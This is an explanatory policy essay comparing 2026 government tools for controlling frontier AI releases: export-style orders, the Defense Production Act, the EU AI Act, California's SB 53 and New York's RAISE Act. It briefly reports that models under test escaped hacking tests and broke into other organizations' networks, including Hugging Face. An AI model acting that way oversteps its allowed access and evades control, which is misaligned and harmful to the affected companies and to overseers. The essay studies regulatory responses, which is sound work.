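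The preview began on June 26. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light" for a wider launch. A White House official objected to this description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that release timing was entirely up to the companies. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after a 13-day preview.

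OpenAI publicly confirmed that officials influenced this release. It wrote at the preview's launch that, "at their request," it was starting with trusted partners, and that such a process should not become the long-term default. It is less certain that the June 12 order persuaded the company. OpenAI had been working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, and Anthropic had itself chosen in April to give its first Mythos model only to selected partners. Still, any lab that got such a request in late June knew what had just happened to a competitor. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models."

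The government showed that it could delay a release, but it is unclear whether the 13 days made the model safer. OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards before the preview began, and neither side has described a flaw that the extra tests found or a fix that followed.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president power over private industry for national defense. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) identifies three powers that matter for AI. The government routinely uses the first, which lets it require a company to fill defense orders before its other orders. The second lets the president decide how companies distribute materials and services, and make them accept contracts. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War but has seldom used the power to allocate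 goods since. The third lets the government demand information.

President Biden used the information power in his October 2023 order on AI. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report on the training, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump canceled the order. The requirement applied while a model was still in training, much earlier than any test before release. But the order set no standard that the model had to meet.

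Hegseth's threat in February 2026 to make Anthropic supply Claude without its two limits went much further. The government could argue that Claude without the limits was the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it didn't sell such a product, and the regulations normally let a company refuse an order for something it does not supply. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend. Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempt a decade ago to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge rejected.

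Hegseth dropped the threat and chose the supply chain risk designation. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observed that having a possible power can be enough to get a result without using it. The threat did not work on Anthropic, which kept its two limits. The Act is also better suited to obtaining a product than to holding one back. Its most useful part for safety is probably the power Biden used, because it can cover unreleased models.

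### The EU AI Act

The European Union set out its powers in advance in the AI Act, which has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose a "systemic risk," and its developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model from the EU market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with sales of $50 billion, the maximum would be

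0.03 × $50 billion = $1.5 billion.

In summer 2026, models under test broke into other organizations' systems, in incidents involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. These incidents gave the Commission its first case. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) was the first to report, in October, that the Commission's AI Office was looking into them. The office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December.

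The Commission may find that the law does not cover what happened. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's scope. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models were being tested when they got out. But the exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions," which arguably includes a test in which a model enters a real company's network. The labs can answer that they never meant to test anything there. The Commission can also point to its own guidelines, under which a model's life begins at the start of its main training run. On that view, a developer's duty to manage serious risks begins long before the first sale, at least for a model it later sells in Europe.

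A broad reading of the exemption would leave the Commission unable to act on the year's most worrying accidents, while it could still act against a public chatbot that had caused none. A narrow reading could discourage labs from running the hacking tests that reveal such dangers.

There is little evidence yet that the Act has changed what labs do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, and Meta refused. The signatories promised to write down how they manage severe risks, but these three already had such policies. There would be better evidence that the threat of a fine works if, for example, a lab moved its hacking tests to computers with no internet connection after the Commission's October request and said why.

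### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its main duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each model they release. They must tell a state emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

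SB 53 also covers a lab's internal use of its models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risks from that use. But the law counts a loss of control as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a model that escapes a hacking test and breaks into a company's network without hurting anyone may not qualify.

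The large American labs have published the required frameworks. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it made existing practice compulsory, so its framework shows little change. The law probably matters more where a lab might otherwise have stopped publishing or published late. Google, for instance, released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before publishing its safety documentation.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 lets outsiders ask the attorney general to enforce such commitments, whereas before they could only complain that a company had broken a voluntary promise. However, a lab that faces penalties for breaking its own framework has a reason to promise less in the next version.

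New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so it has no results yet. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. Neither state will be able to stop a release under these laws. New York's law will require developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will oversee them. Fines will run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

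### Amodei's proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Days before the June order, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* set out his fuller plan for legislation. Frontier labs would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and host evaluators inside the company. The government could block dangerous training. A lab would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

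Most of these measures apply before release. The waiting period, for example, would give evaluators time to study a model before it wrote much of its successor's code. Neither an export order nor a test of a finished product would normally apply at that stage.

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture." He had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Strictly, the term describes a regulator that serves its industry, as Japan's nuclear safety agency did. Sacks means that a leading company wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. Safety rules can burden small companies more than large ones. If outside testing cost $20 million a year, a lab with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on testing, while a startup with $200 million would spend 10%.

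A high threshold, like the one in SB 53, would answer much of this objection. The waiting period is also poorly suited to holding back rivals, because the lab with the strongest model has the most to lose from waiting. Capture in the strict sense is a more serious danger. Evaluators who work inside a lab for years may come to depend on it for information and future jobs, and a small agency might let the leading labs write its technical standards. Congress could limit that risk by rotating the evaluators and having them report to a body that does not promote the industry.

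### Orders and statutes compared

| | June 2026 order | EU AI Act | SB 53 | Amodei's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About a day from Jassy's call to shutdown | Months from the incidents to a possible investigation | Cannot stop a release | Depends on the final law |
| Predictability | No published criteria | Published duties, with a disputed exemption | Published duties | Rules known in advance |
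| Legal basis | New and untested use of a 2018 law | Law written for AI | Law written for AI | Needs an act of Congress |
| Models used only inside the lab | Barred foreign employees | Disputed before a model goes on sale | Regular summaries of risk | Evaluators in the lab and limits on training |

Speed matters when a dangerous model is already in use, especially if someone could steal it or publish its weights. But in June the government acted before the two sides had agreed on what the jailbreak could do. A mistaken order can also cost American labs business. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) warned in August that customers who can't predict whether an American model will stay available may switch to Chinese ones. They wrote that shares in one Chinese lab had roughly doubled after the June shutdown.

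A statute could let officials stop a release in an emergency for ten days on their own authority, then require them to show their evidence to a court or an independent panel. The senators asked the administration for several parts of such a process, including standards for emergency action, a chance for the company to present technical evidence, and an appeal. The company would still lose ten days of sales if officials were wrong, but it would know how to get its product back on the market.

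Statutes have their own legal weaknesses, as the argument over the EU's research exemption shows. Legislators also have to define a danger before they know what form it will take, and California's definition of an incident already looks too narrow for the events of last summer.

The June order restricted the use of Mythos 5 inside Anthropic, but only for foreign nationals. American employees could have kept using the model for any internal purpose, while a foreign safety researcher would have needed a license to study its flaws. Commerce's authority is over who receives a technology, so it would not have prevented that summer's break-ins by models being tested.
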